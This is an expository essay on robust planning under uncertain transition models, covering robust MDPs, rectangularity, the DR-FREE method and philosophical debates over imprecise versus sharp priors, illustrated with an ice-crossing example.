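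Early methods were slow. *Markov decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities* (1994) described each set by linear inequalities, which suit statistical confidence limits, but such methods typically had to solve many linear programs. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, then showed that robust planning need not cost much more than ordinary planning. Both used a robust version of the Bellman equation:

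V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ]

U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the agent considers possible for action a in state s. This equation differs from the ordinary one only in the inner minimum.

### Finding the worst case

The inner minimum is easy to find when the agent has a lower and an upper limit for each probability. The agent first gives every possible next state its lower limit. It then adds the remaining probability to the least valuable state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the second least valuable, and so on until no probability remains.

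Suppose that an agent that falls through the ice sometimes climbs out and returns to the start, which is worth 0.7 because the detour is still open:

| Next state | Value | Limits | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Start | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pit | 0 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.3 |

The lower limits add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 of the probability to assign. The pit gets 0.25, which brings it to its upper limit, and the start gets the other 0.1. The worst average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64, so with the step cost the ice is worth 0.54 and the agent takes the detour. Assigning the remaining probability to the most valuable state first would give the max-max version.

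Intervals can be far too pessimistic when an action has many possible results. Suppose an agent tries an action a hundred times and sees each of ten next states ten times. An interval of two standard errors around each estimated probability runs from 0.04 to 0.16. In the worst case, the five least valuable states have probability 0.16 each and the other five 0.04 each, so all ten estimates are wrong by the maximum amount in the harmful direction.

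Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, therefore recommend sets that limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate, which restricts the errors jointly. In this example, the 95 percent confidence region contains only distributions with a divergence below about 0.085. The worst-case distribution under the intervals has a divergence of 0.19, so the data nearly rule it out. The inner minimum over such a set can be found by searching over a single number.

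Iyengar timed robust value iteration on random problems, using a related kind of set. It needed about as many iterations as ordinary value iteration, but took nearly twice as long with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000.

### Worst case, regret or average

With p anywhere from 0.7 to 0.99, the ice is worth between 0.6 and 0.89 and the detour is worth 0.7. Different rules lead to different routes:

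| Rule | Ice | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst case | 0.6 | 0.7 | detour |
| Highest best case | 0.89 | 0.7 | ice |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.1 | 0.19 | ice |
| Highest uniform average | 0.745 | 0.7 | ice |

Regret here is the difference, on a single trip, between what the agent gets and what it would have got if it had known p. The regret from crossing is largest at p = 0.7, where the detour would have been worth 0.1 more, and the regret from taking the detour is largest at p = 0.99, where crossing the ice would have been worth 0.19 more.

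The worst-case rule guarantees that, if the set contains the true model, the agent's expected reward is at least the value it calculated. This matters when someone has to certify a robot before anyone uses it, or when an agent gets only one attempt. But the agent's rewards already include the penalty for a fall, so the rule adds more caution, about p itself. It also ignores the upper end of the range. If p is between 0.79 and 1, the agent still takes the detour, although crossing would lower its expected reward by at most 0.01 and could raise it by as much as 0.2.

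Minimizing the maximum regret takes both ends of the range into account. For these two routes, an agent using this rule chooses the ice whenever the midpoint of the range is above 0.8, as it would with a uniform average. If the agent may choose at random, it can reduce its maximum regret to 0.066 by crossing with probability 0.66.

A drawback of the regret rule is that options the agent doesn't take can change its choice. Suppose there is also a boat that needs thin ice, worth 0.85 at p = 0.7 and nothing at p = 0.99, with its value falling steadily in between. The maximum regret is now 0.25 for the ice, 0.19 for the detour and 0.89 for the boat, so adding the boat makes the agent switch from the ice to the detour.

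Averaging avoids this, and it earns the most over many lakes if the agent averages with the right weights. A range alone doesn't supply those weights. Treating all values of p as equally likely gives an average of 0.845. The agent could equally describe the ice by the attempt on which it would fall on average, which ranges from 3.3 to 100. If it treats all those values as equally likely, the average of p rises to 0.965. (Whether a rational agent must have such weights at all is a separate dispute.)

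*Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) proposes rules between the average and the worst case. For example, the agent might maximize the value it can count on with 90 percent probability. This rule also needs weights. With uniform weights, that value is 0.63 for crossing the ice, so the agent takes the detour. It would cross only if it accepted at least a 35 percent chance that crossing was worth less than the value it counted on.

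A planner who has good weights for the models and faces many similar choices has little reason to ignore the average result across the models. Planning for the worst case is easier to defend when the weights would have to be invented and a loss would be hard to recover from.

### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum over transition distributions for each state and action. This is correct only if the distribution chosen for one state and action doesn't restrict the choices for the others. Sets of models with this property are called rectangular, because two independent intervals plotted against each other form a rectangle.

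Probabilities that share a cause don't vary independently. Suppose the agent has to cross ice to an island and then take a boat to the hut. In cold weather the ice crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 and the boat crossing with probability 0.5, and in warm weather these probabilities are swapped. The whole trip succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in either weather.

The robust Bellman equation is solved backward from the island, where the boat's worst-case probability of success is 0.5. At the shore, the worst-case probability for the ice is also 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, which would require warm weather on the ice and cold weather on the boat during the same trip. If another route succeeded with probability 0.4 in any weather, the agent would take it, lowering its chance of success by 0.05 with no benefit in return. The relative error grows with the length of the trip.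 With five such pairs of crossings, the true chance of success is 1.8 percent and the rectangular estimate is 0.1 percent.

A weaker version of the condition requires independence between states but not between actions in the same state. Suppose the agent can cross by ice or by boat from the same shore, and either route leads straight to the hut. If the weather can depend on the agent's choice, each option succeeds with probability 0.5 in the worst case. If the weather must be set before the choice, the agent can flip a coin and succeed with probability 0.7 in either weather. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that the weaker condition generally leads to less cautious policies. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes on robust MDPs, warns that a policy that chooses at random may be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical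 treatments.

The transition probabilities might also change between visits to the same state. The robust Bellman equation allows this, although in many applications the true probabilities are fixed but unknown. Iyengar proves that allowing such changes doesn't make the worst case any worse for a policy that always acts the same way in the same state, because the most harmful probabilities for that policy are the same at every visit.

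With a rectangular set, learning can't improve an agent's guarantee, even if the true probabilities are fixed. Suppose a fall ends only the current trip and p is fixed somewhere between 0.7 and 0.99. If p is 0.7, every crossing loses 0.1 on average, so an agent that wants the best guarantee never tries the ice, however many trips lie ahead. It would therefore miss up to 0.19 on every trip.

Learning can raise the guaranteed success rate when the probabilities share a cause. If the weather never changes, an agent choosing between the ice and the boat can try both and learn which works better. Over many trips, its success rate approaches 0.9 in either weather. With a rectangular set, both options could be bad at once, so the guaranteed rate would be only 0.5.

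### Planning when uncertainties share a cause

Without rectangularity, the planner can't work backwards one state at a time, because the worst case for the boat crossing depends on which weather was assumed for the ice crossing. Instead, the planner has to evaluate each plan under every complete model. With two kinds of weather, that means evaluating each plan twice. But if there are n unknown facts that each affect several crossings, such as whether a spring is running or a dam is open, there are 2ⁿ models.

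Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so a method that always solved it quickly could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Ou and Bi credit Bagnell and colleagues with a different proof in 2001.

One such puzzle is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. The question is whether some assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. The puzzle becomes a planning problem if the agent is sent to a random condition and rewarded only if all three statements there are false. Nature sets each statement's truth value, which applies in every condition where the statement appears. Nature can keep the expected reward at zero only if the puzzle has a solution. Finding the worst case is therefore at least as hard as solving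 the puzzle, even though the agent has no decisions to make.

Some weaker conditions keep the problem manageable. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits how often the probabilities can differ from their usual values. Suppose a route crosses ten sheets of ice that each normally hold with probability 0.95, but the probability for any sheet could be as low as 0.7. The worst-case chance of success is 2.8 percent if all ten may be weak, and 33 percent if at most two may be. The limit is reasonable if sheets weaken independently and rarely. If each sheet has a 5 percent chance of being weak, more than two of the ten will be weak only about 1 percent of the time.

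Whether this helps with computation depends on when nature chooses the weak states. If it chooses them in advance, the problem is still NP-hard. Mannor and colleagues solve the case where nature chooses during the trip and the agent notices each deviation afterwards. They use backward induction, with the number of remaining deviations added to the state.

Grand-Clément's notes cover two other conditions. In a k-rectangular set, nature's past choices leave at most k different sets of options for its remaining choices, so the planner can track which set applies. The trip to the island qualifies, because once nature has chosen cold ice, only the cold boat remains. In an r-rectangular set, every transition is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions that vary independently. A lake with two kinds of ice might fit if the agent knows how much of each kind lies on every route.

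### Where the set comes from

When an agent has data, it can use a confidence region. Wiesemann and colleagues build one from a history of observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen probability. The worst-case value then holds as a guarantee with at least that probability. A higher confidence level requires a larger set, which can change the route:

| Safe crossings | Confidence | Lowest p in the set | Route |
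|---|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 | 80% | 0.80 | ice |
| 85 of 100 | 95% | 0.78 | detour |
| 340 of 400 | 95% | 0.81 | ice |

(These sets use the Kullback–Leibler limit. The first lower end is 0.802, just above the break-even point.)

Iyengar measured this tradeoff on random stopping problems, in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or continue and incur a penalty. At 95 percent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary policy under the estimated model, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times the ordinary policy's. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. The comparison used the estimated model and the worst model in the set, not the process that generated the data, so it does not show which policy would have earned more in practice.

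When there is no data, experts can supply the limits. An engineer may be willing to say that a part fails between 1 and 5 percent of the time but not to give a single figure. Someone could also list a few scenarios, in which case the running time of Nilim and El Ghaoui's method grows in proportion to the number of scenarios for each state and action. Simplifying a model can also produce a set. If a planner merges thick and thin ice into one state to save computation, the chance of a safe crossing from that state becomes a range.

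A rough set may be good enough. In a path-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the robust route had a much better worst-case travel time even when they only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty. But the guarantee no longer holds if the set is too small to include the true model, and an overly large set makes the agent refuse every risk, as the range from 0 to 1 does on the ice.

### When the agent cannot see its state

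Partial observability makes a set of models harder to use, because the agent also needs the transition probabilities to infer the current state. Suppose a channel freezes overnight with a probability between 0.7 and 0.99, and fog hides it in the morning. The agent hears running water, which it would hear with probability 0.1 if the channel were frozen and 0.8 if it were open. Bayes' rule gives a 23 percent chance that the channel is frozen if the agent starts from 0.7, and 93 percent if it starts from 0.99.

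The agent therefore has a set of belief states instead of one, and in this case the observation widened the range. A robust planner has to handle such sets and account for nature's choices, which affect both the outcome and what the agent concludes from it.

### DR-FREE

In *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, Shafiei, Jesawada, Friston and colleagues (2025) add worst-case planning to active inference. Their method, DR-FREE, keeps the goal fixed and treats the dynamics as uncertain. They call this uncertainty "ambiguity", which differs from the ambiguity term in expected free energy.

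The agent has a trained transition model P̄, which may be wrong. For each state and action, it considers every transition model P whose divergence from P̄ is at most a radius η(s, a). It looks for the policy π that solves

min over π, max over P of { KL(p‖q) + E[ Σ c(s) + c(a) ] }, with KL(P‖P̄) ≤ η(s, a)

Here p is the distribution over whole sequences of states and actions that the policy and environment jointly produce. The reference distribution q can encode the goal, and c(s) and c(a) are the costs of states and actions. Each state and action has its own radius, so the set is rectangular, and DR-FREE would also combine warm ice with a cold boat.

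The maximum over P ranges over infinitely many distributions, but Shafiei and colleagues reduce it to a convex problem in a single number. The best policy then has an explicit form:

π(a | s) ∝ q(a | s) · exp( −c(a) − η(s, a) − c̃(s, a) )

The last two terms in the exponent add up to what Shafiei and colleagues call the cost of ambiguity, the highest free energy that any environment in the set could produce after that action. The agent starts with its default action probabilities, q(a | s), and lowers the probability of actions with a bad worst case. If the radius is zero, the agent acts as if it trusts P̄ completely. When the radius is very large, c̃ stops depending on the radius and η dominates. An action whose radius is larger by one then becomes about 2.7 times less probable, whatever it leads to.

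Shafiei and colleagues tested DR-FREE on small wheeled robots that had to reach a target in a 3 by 2 metre area without hitting obstacles. They biased the training data by shifting each recorded position by a tenth of the robot's previous position. With a model trained on this data, DR-FREE reached the target without a collision in every simulated run, and it also succeeded on a real robot. An agent that ignored the ambiguity crashed unless the shortest path happened to be clear, and planning further ahead did not help. When they gave the agent the correct transition model, it completed the task with a radius of zero.

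These results support the method, but they depend heavily on the radius. Shafiei and colleagues calculated it from the divergence between the goal distribution and the trained model, not from the model's errors. This made the radius smaller near the target, which in itself drew the robot there. When they increased the radius by 50 percent, the robot headed for the target regardless of the obstacles and crashed. Preparing for a larger set of environments made the robot less safe because avoiding uncertainty had become more important than avoiding obstacles.

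With a planning horizon of only two steps, MaxDiff, a method that favours varied movement, reached the target in 25 to 40 percent of runs, while DR-FREE succeeded consistently with a reference distribution built from the same settings. With more samples and a suitable horizon, MaxDiff also succeeded in all 12 runs, so a wrong model did not make the task impossible for a method without explicit robustness.

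In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk forward for 1,000 steps, using a model learned from 10,000 random movements. DR-FREE had the highest average return:

| Method | Runs that ended in failure |
|---|---|
| DR-FREE | 0% |
| Same method with zero radius | 6% |
| MaxDiff | 20% |
| NN-MPPI, a sampling-based planner | 23% |

Each method had 30 runs, so the first two rows differ by about two runs, which could easily be due to chance.

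In *Learning-Based Robust Control*, Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026) extend DR-FREE to an agent that learns both its transition model and its costs. They treat the running cost as part of the state, so an error in the costs becomes an error in the transitions. If a cost may be wrong by up to Δ and the recorded cost has noise with standard deviation σ, increasing the radius by Δ²/(2σ²) is enough to account for the error. They trained a policy for a robot arm in simulation, and the real arm completed a tabletop task without further training. The designer still has to supply the radius for the dynamics.

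## Whether a rational agent should hold a single prior

An agent that places p between 0.7 and 0.99 could choose one distribution over that range, such as the uniform one, and take the route with the highest average value. The agent would then have a precise prior but still be uncertain about p. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a rational agent must choose a single distribution or may keep the whole range.

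### The case for a set

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues for single priors but begins with an example that favours sets of priors. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste, such as 18 or 54 percent, seems arbitrary.

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1985) separates two reasons for describing a belief with a range of probabilities. The first is that the agent may have an exact degree of belief that nobody, including the agent, can measure, which is compatible with a single prior. The second is that the evidence may not support any exact degree. Levi argues that in this case even an agent with perfect self-knowledge should keep a range instead of a single prior.

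James Joyce adds that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an agent that assigns 0.5 to heads, either because half of a hundred tosses came up heads or because it knows nothing about the coin. A set of probabilities can represent the first belief as 0.5 and the second as the range from 0 to 1. Defenders of single priors answer that the two beliefs respond differently to new tosses, just as a Dirichlet prior with counts of 100 and 100 shifts less than one with counts of 1 and 1. But this difference can't justify preferring a bet on the well-tested coin, because a single bet has the same expected value on either coin.

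A single prior also depends on how the agent describes its problem, as it did when the agent averaged over p or over the number of attempts before a fall. The encyclopedia gives a real example from climate science. The time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls, so a flat prior over one is not flat over the other.

Finally, the agent may know the probabilities of two events but not how they are related. If each of two sheets of ice holds with probability 0.9, the chance that both hold is anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. An agent that multiplies the two numbers and gets 0.81 has assumed that the sheets are independent.

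Sets don't remove all arbitrariness, because the agent still has to choose their limits, for example by picking a confidence level.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem reasonable to many people but that no single prior can explain. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 if it wins:

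| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose I over II and IV over III. If they were maximizing their expected winnings under a single prior, the first choice would mean they thought red more likely than black. The second would mean the reverse, since III and IV both win on yellow.

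An agent that maximizes its worst case chooses this way. In the worst case, bet I is worth $33 and bet II is worth nothing, while bet IV is worth $67 and bet III is worth $33. Levi's rule is more permissive. It allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so it permits either bet in each pair. The agent may then use the worst case to choose between them.

The choices don't prove that people have sets of beliefs. Experimenters have often observed these choices, but the encyclopedia cites some studies in which they were less common. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested in 2009 that people choose this way out of habit, because in ordinary life anyone who offers a bet probably has an advantage. If the owner of the urn could choose its contents after hearing the bet, they would put in few black balls for bet II and few yellow ones for bet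 III. An agent who had a single prior and suspected this would also choose I and IV.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against sets of priors uses two bets on, say, whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent cares only about money and knows that it will be offered both bets, one straight after the other, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is worse whatever the weather.

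If the agent puts the chance of rain at x, bet A is worth 15 − 25x and bet B is worth 25x − 10. Bet A is worth taking when x is below 0.6 and bet B when x is above 0.4, so an agent with a single prior always takes at least one. If the agent instead holds a range of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth between −5 and 12.5, and bet B between −7.5 and 10. Levi's rule allows the agent to refuse either bet, so it may refuse both and miss the $5 it would be certain to gain by taking both.

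Elga considers it irrational to refuse both bets, and argues that no rule for choosing with sets of priors rules this out without other unacceptable consequences. Levi accepts that an agent may refuse both. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also defends sets, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. This reply keeps the permissive rules but allows a rational agent to pass up a guaranteed gain.

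Under a stricter rule, the agent would bet as if the chance of rain were 0.45, the midpoint of its range. It would accept both bets, and it would set a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga objects that evidence too weak to support an exact probability is also too weak to support an exact price.

Other replies make the second choice depend on the first. An agent that refuses bet A could narrow its range to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would make it accept bet B. But it would then be changing its mind about the weather without new evidence. Elga compares this to a person who becomes confident of rain by putting on a rain poncho.

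The agent could instead keep its beliefs unchanged and plan to accept bet B if it refuses bet A. Or it could judge sequences of choices as well as single ones, so that refusing either bet is acceptable but refusing both is not. Elga makes the same objection to both proposals. An agent that has refused bet A faces the same possible gains and losses from bet B as one that was never offered bet A, so if it cares only about money, the earlier offer shouldn't affect its choice. Both proposals require rejecting the principle that only future consequences matter. Defenders of resolute choice, who think that agents should sometimes follow a plan simply because they made it, are willing to do so.

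The worst-case rule escapes Elga's argument, as he concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). An agent that follows the rule and reasons backwards from the second bet can predict that if it accepts bet A, it will also accept bet B, because accepting guarantees $5, while refusing could be worth −$5. If it refuses bet A, it will also refuse bet B, because accepting could be worth −$7.50. Its first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets.

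Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people with vague beliefs can't predict their own choices this well. Someone who is unsure about rain on a distant date may pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, then refuse the same ticket five minutes later. The objection has less force for a planning program, which can apply one rule consistently and calculate what it will do later. Mahtani thinks that defenders of the replies based on plans and sequences can allow for such wavering but still have to answer Elga's argument.

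*Credal Dilemmas* (Moss, 2014) argues that choices over time are actually evidence for sets of priors, and compares agents who have such sets to people in moral dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that sets could still describe belief correctly even if every choice rule for them failed. If that failure did rule out sets, Elga's argument would also show that no two goods can be incomparable, which seems too strong.

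The argument still has supporters. Vasco Grilo uses it in a 2026 forum post that shares the title of Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He rejects the view that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer one action to another, because that view relies on unsharp probabilities.

### Evidence that widens a belief

Working backwards saves the $5, but Elga points out that the worst-case rule can also make an agent pay to avoid relevant information. A coin puzzle by Roger White, described in Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), shows how this happens. Jack knows whether a certain statement is true, and Mark has no idea. Jack paints over both sides of a fair coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He writes whichever is true, the statement or its negation, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Then he tosses the coin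 in front of Mark.

If the statement lands face up, the coin shows heads exactly when the statement is true. Mark's belief about the statement is the range from 0 to 1, and each distribution in his set draws its own conclusion:

| Probability of the statement | Heads before the toss | Heads if the statement is up | Heads if the negation is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
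| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Before the toss, Mark's belief about heads is exactly 0.5. Afterwards, it is the range from 0 to 1, whichever side he sees. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, call this dilation, which occurs when the range after learning strictly contains the range before, for every result the agent might observe. The foggy channel example was not dilation because, although the sound of running water widened the agent's range, silence would have narrowed it to between 0.91 and 0.998.

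White considers dilation absurd. Mark knows in advance that his belief about heads will widen to the full range from 0 to 1. Under the Reflection Principle, agents should believe now what they expect to believe after learning more, so Mark should already have that belief, even though the coin is fair.

Joyce replied in 2010 that Mark won't end up with the same belief either way. The last two columns of the table cover the same range but are mirror images. A distribution that gives heads 0.9 after one result gives it 0.1 after the other, and the average is still 0.5.

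Topey answers that such differences don't normally matter. Suppose Mark is 30 percent sure that Amanda was at a party. Tomorrow he will learn either that Amanda's attendance matched Becky's or that it matched Carl's, and either way he will then be 50 percent sure that Amanda was there. He should move to 50 percent today, even though the two results would link Amanda to different people. Topey also doubts that the separate rows of the table correspond to anything in Mark's mind. Joyce's reply does show that every distribution in the set satisfies the Reflection Principle, so the calculation contains no contradiction, but the problem appears when Mark has to act.

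Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin shows heads. Before looking at the coin, Mark expects to gain 0.1 by buying the ticket. After looking, his worst-case expected gain is −0.4 whichever side he sees, so under the worst-case rule he refuses it. He would therefore pay up to 0.1 not to look. An agent with a single prior never pays to avoid information that only helps it choose. If it gave the statement a probability of 0.9, it would buy the ticket only when the statement was up, and looking would raise its expected gain from 0.1 to 0.25. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with the familiar result that free information is worth having.

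If an agent holds a set of priors, even evidence that clearly favours a hypothesis can widen the range of probabilities it gives that hypothesis. Dorr, in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, imagines that a fair coin decides which of two spinners someone receives. The first lights a lamp with probability 1/3, and the second does so with a probability specified only as the range from 0 to 1. The lamp lights on ten of the first thirty spins. Dorr thinks this should obviously make the person more confident of having the first spinner. With a set of priors, the person's probability of having it instead widens from 0.5 to nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is about one in 200 million, because some distributions for the second spinner predict the observed sequence with certainty.

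A set of priors can also be too wide to learn from. Suppose a sheet of ice is either firm, holding with probability 0.9, or weak, holding with probability 0.2. If the agent's initial probability that the ice is firm ranges from 0 to 1, no number of safe crossings will narrow the range. If it ranges from 0.01 to 0.99 instead, five safe crossings raise the lower limit to 0.95. A set can also fail to narrow because some of its priors barely change with new evidence, such as those with starting counts in the millions. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a wider conflict between representing ambiguity faithfully and making successful decisions, which it calls the "ambiguity dilemma".

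### Plans the agent later rejects

Mark's problem is also a planning problem. Before the toss, his best plan is to buy the ticket whichever side lands up, since every distribution in his set gives this plan an expected gain of 0.1. But once he sees which side landed up, he rejects the plan.

The same thing happens with Ellsberg's urn if the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow. Before learning this, the agent prefers bet IV to bet III because its worst-case expected payoff is $67 rather than $33. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, bet III wins on red, with a probability between 1/3 and 1, and bet IV wins on black, with a probability between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case expected payoff is now $33 for bet III and $0 for bet IV, so the agent wants to switch to bet III. An agent that foresees this would pay up to $33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

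In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed which sets prevent such reversals when the agent updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The set must contain every distribution formed by combining any of its distributions over what the agent will learn next with any of its possible beliefs after each result. This is rectangularity, the condition that lets the robust Bellman equation work one step at a time.

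In the urn, the probability of yellow is between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red given that the ball isn't yellow is between 1/3 and 1. In the original set of distributions these numbers are linked, because red can be as low as 1/3 of the remaining balls only if there are no yellow ones. A rectangular set doesn't preserve this link. It includes a distribution in which yellow has probability 2/3 and red makes up a third of the rest, so red has probability 1/9. It also includes one in which there are no yellow or black balls, so red is certain.

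With this larger set, the agent chooses bet III from the start, because it is worth at least $33 and bet IV may be worth nothing. The agent then has no reason to switch. But it stays consistent by ignoring the one thing it knew for certain, that a third of the balls are red, and it no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. The set it needs also depends on what it will learn and when. If it won't learn whether the ball is yellow, it can keep the original set.

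Al-Najjar and Weinstein found this unacceptable, arguing that agents who make Ellsberg's choices end up avoiding information or letting irrelevant past decisions affect what they do. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that an agent can foresee its later choices and plan around them. Avoiding information is then a way to commit itself, much as people may keep temptation out of sight. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff had already shown in 2007 that an agent can follow its plan if the way it updates depends on which plan it chose. This allows both Ellsberg's choices and consistency, but like the planning reply to Elga, it requires the agent's choices to depend on its past as well as its prospects.

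For a planning program, foresight is the simplest of these remedies because it doesn't need an artificial set or a special updating rule. However, the program may end up with a plan that has a lower guarantee than the one it would choose if it could commit in advance.

### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, seems to favour single priors. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every possible model and better under at least one. Wald showed that, under suitable conditions, every undominated policy is optimal for some single prior over the models, or is a limit of policies that are.

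Suppose the ice holds with probability 0.7 or 0.99, and a guide offers a third route:

| Policy | Value if p = 0.7 | Value if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| Detour | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Toss a coin between ice and detour | 0.65 | 0.795 |
| Guide's route | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The guide's route beats the ice in one case and the detour in the other, but tossing a coin to choose between the ice and the detour dominates it. The guide's route is also not optimal for any prior, because it beats the detour only if the agent gives p = 0.99 a weight above 0.8, and beats the ice only if that weight is below about 0.11. The ice is optimal for weights above 0.34 and the detour for weights below that. At the threshold the two are equally good, so the coin toss is optimal too.

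The limits matter when there are infinitely many models. For example, someone who measures an unknown position once, with normally distributed error, may report the measurement as the estimate. If the position could be anywhere on an infinite line, no prior makes this exactly optimal, but increasingly flat priors come arbitrarily close.

The theorem explains why no single prior recommends refusing both of Elga's bets, since accepting both dominates refusing both. Ellsberg's choices narrowly escape domination. If all the bets concern the same draw, I and IV together pay $100 whatever the colour, and so do II and III. An agent that paid $1 to swap II for I and $1 to swap III for IV would end up with $98 when it could have had $100. Levi would answer that an agent offered both pairs together should compare the four combinations, and would then have no reason to pay.

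The theorem applies only to complete policies, and an agent that makes its choices separately may need a different prior for each. Considered separately, refusing bet A is optimal if the chance of rain is at least 0.6, and refusing bet B is optimal if that chance is at most 0.4. No single prior supports both refusals, even though each is reasonable by itself.

The theorem also does not show that the agent has to believe the prior that makes its policy optimal. An agent can choose a policy by its worst-case performance, and an observer can work out a matching prior afterwards. This may even be more practical, because robust planning with a rectangular set takes far less computation than exact Bayes-adaptive planning.

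Being undominated is also a weak standard. An agent that always takes the detour is undominated, because its policy is optimal if p is 0.7. So is an agent that keeps crossing the ice however often it falls, because its policy is optimal under a prior that is certain p is 0.99. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either prior, or to expect a good prior to be concentrated. A uniform distribution over p is also a single prior, and an agent that plans with it can try the ice and change its mind.

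## When the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses

Bayes' rule only shifts an agent's belief among the hypotheses its prior includes, so if the prior gives the true environment a probability of zero, that probability stays at zero whatever the agent sees. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. A uniform prior over p, the chance that the ice holds, covers every fixed value of p but is still misspecified if the ice weakens with each crossing.

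### The closest wrong hypothesis

Suppose a fall ends only the current trip. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the ice holds with probability 0.5 and that it holds with probability 0.9, and gives them equal weight. The true probability is 0.75, which makes crossing the ice worth 0.65, while the detour is worth 0.7. The agent watches other travellers cross before it sets out.

Each safe crossing multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 hypothesis by 1.8, and each fall divides them by 5. If 75 of the first hundred crossings are safe, the odds reach 47 to 1. The agent then forecasts a safe crossing with probability 0.89 and crosses the ice, which gives it more data of the same kind. After 200 crossings with the same share safe, the odds are about 2,200 to 1. The agent expects nearly 0.8 per trip but still averages 0.65, less than the 0.7 it would get from the detour.

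Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the agent's belief ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth from each hypothesis. Here the divergence is 0.131 for the hypothesis 0.5 and 0.092 for 0.9, so each crossing raises the logarithm of the odds in favor of 0.9 by the difference, about 0.04, on average. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer sets of hypotheses and gave conditions that determine how fast the belief concentrates.

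The divergence doesn't depend on the rewards, so the closest hypothesis may or may not lead to the right route:

| True p | Final belief | Route | Loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | detour | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | detour | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | ice | 0.05 |
| 0.79 | 0.9 | ice | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | ice | 0 |

The final belief is wrong in every row, but the agent loses only when p lies between about 0.73, where the two hypotheses fit equally well, and the break-even point of 0.8. Adding 0.7 as a third hypothesis would remove the loss at p = 0.75. Its divergence from the true environment would be 0.006, the smallest of the three, so the agent would become certain of 0.7 and take the detour.

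The data are enough to reject p = 0.9. The agent expects one fall in ten crossings but sees one in four, and over a thousand crossings that excess is 16 standard deviations. But Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and 0.5 fits the data even worse, so the agent still favors 0.9.

An agent that never updated its weights would do better here. It would keep them equal, forecast 0.7, take the detour and earn 0.7 on every trip. Bervoets, Faure and Renou study Berk's setting and identify a way that departing from Bayes' rule may benefit a single learner.

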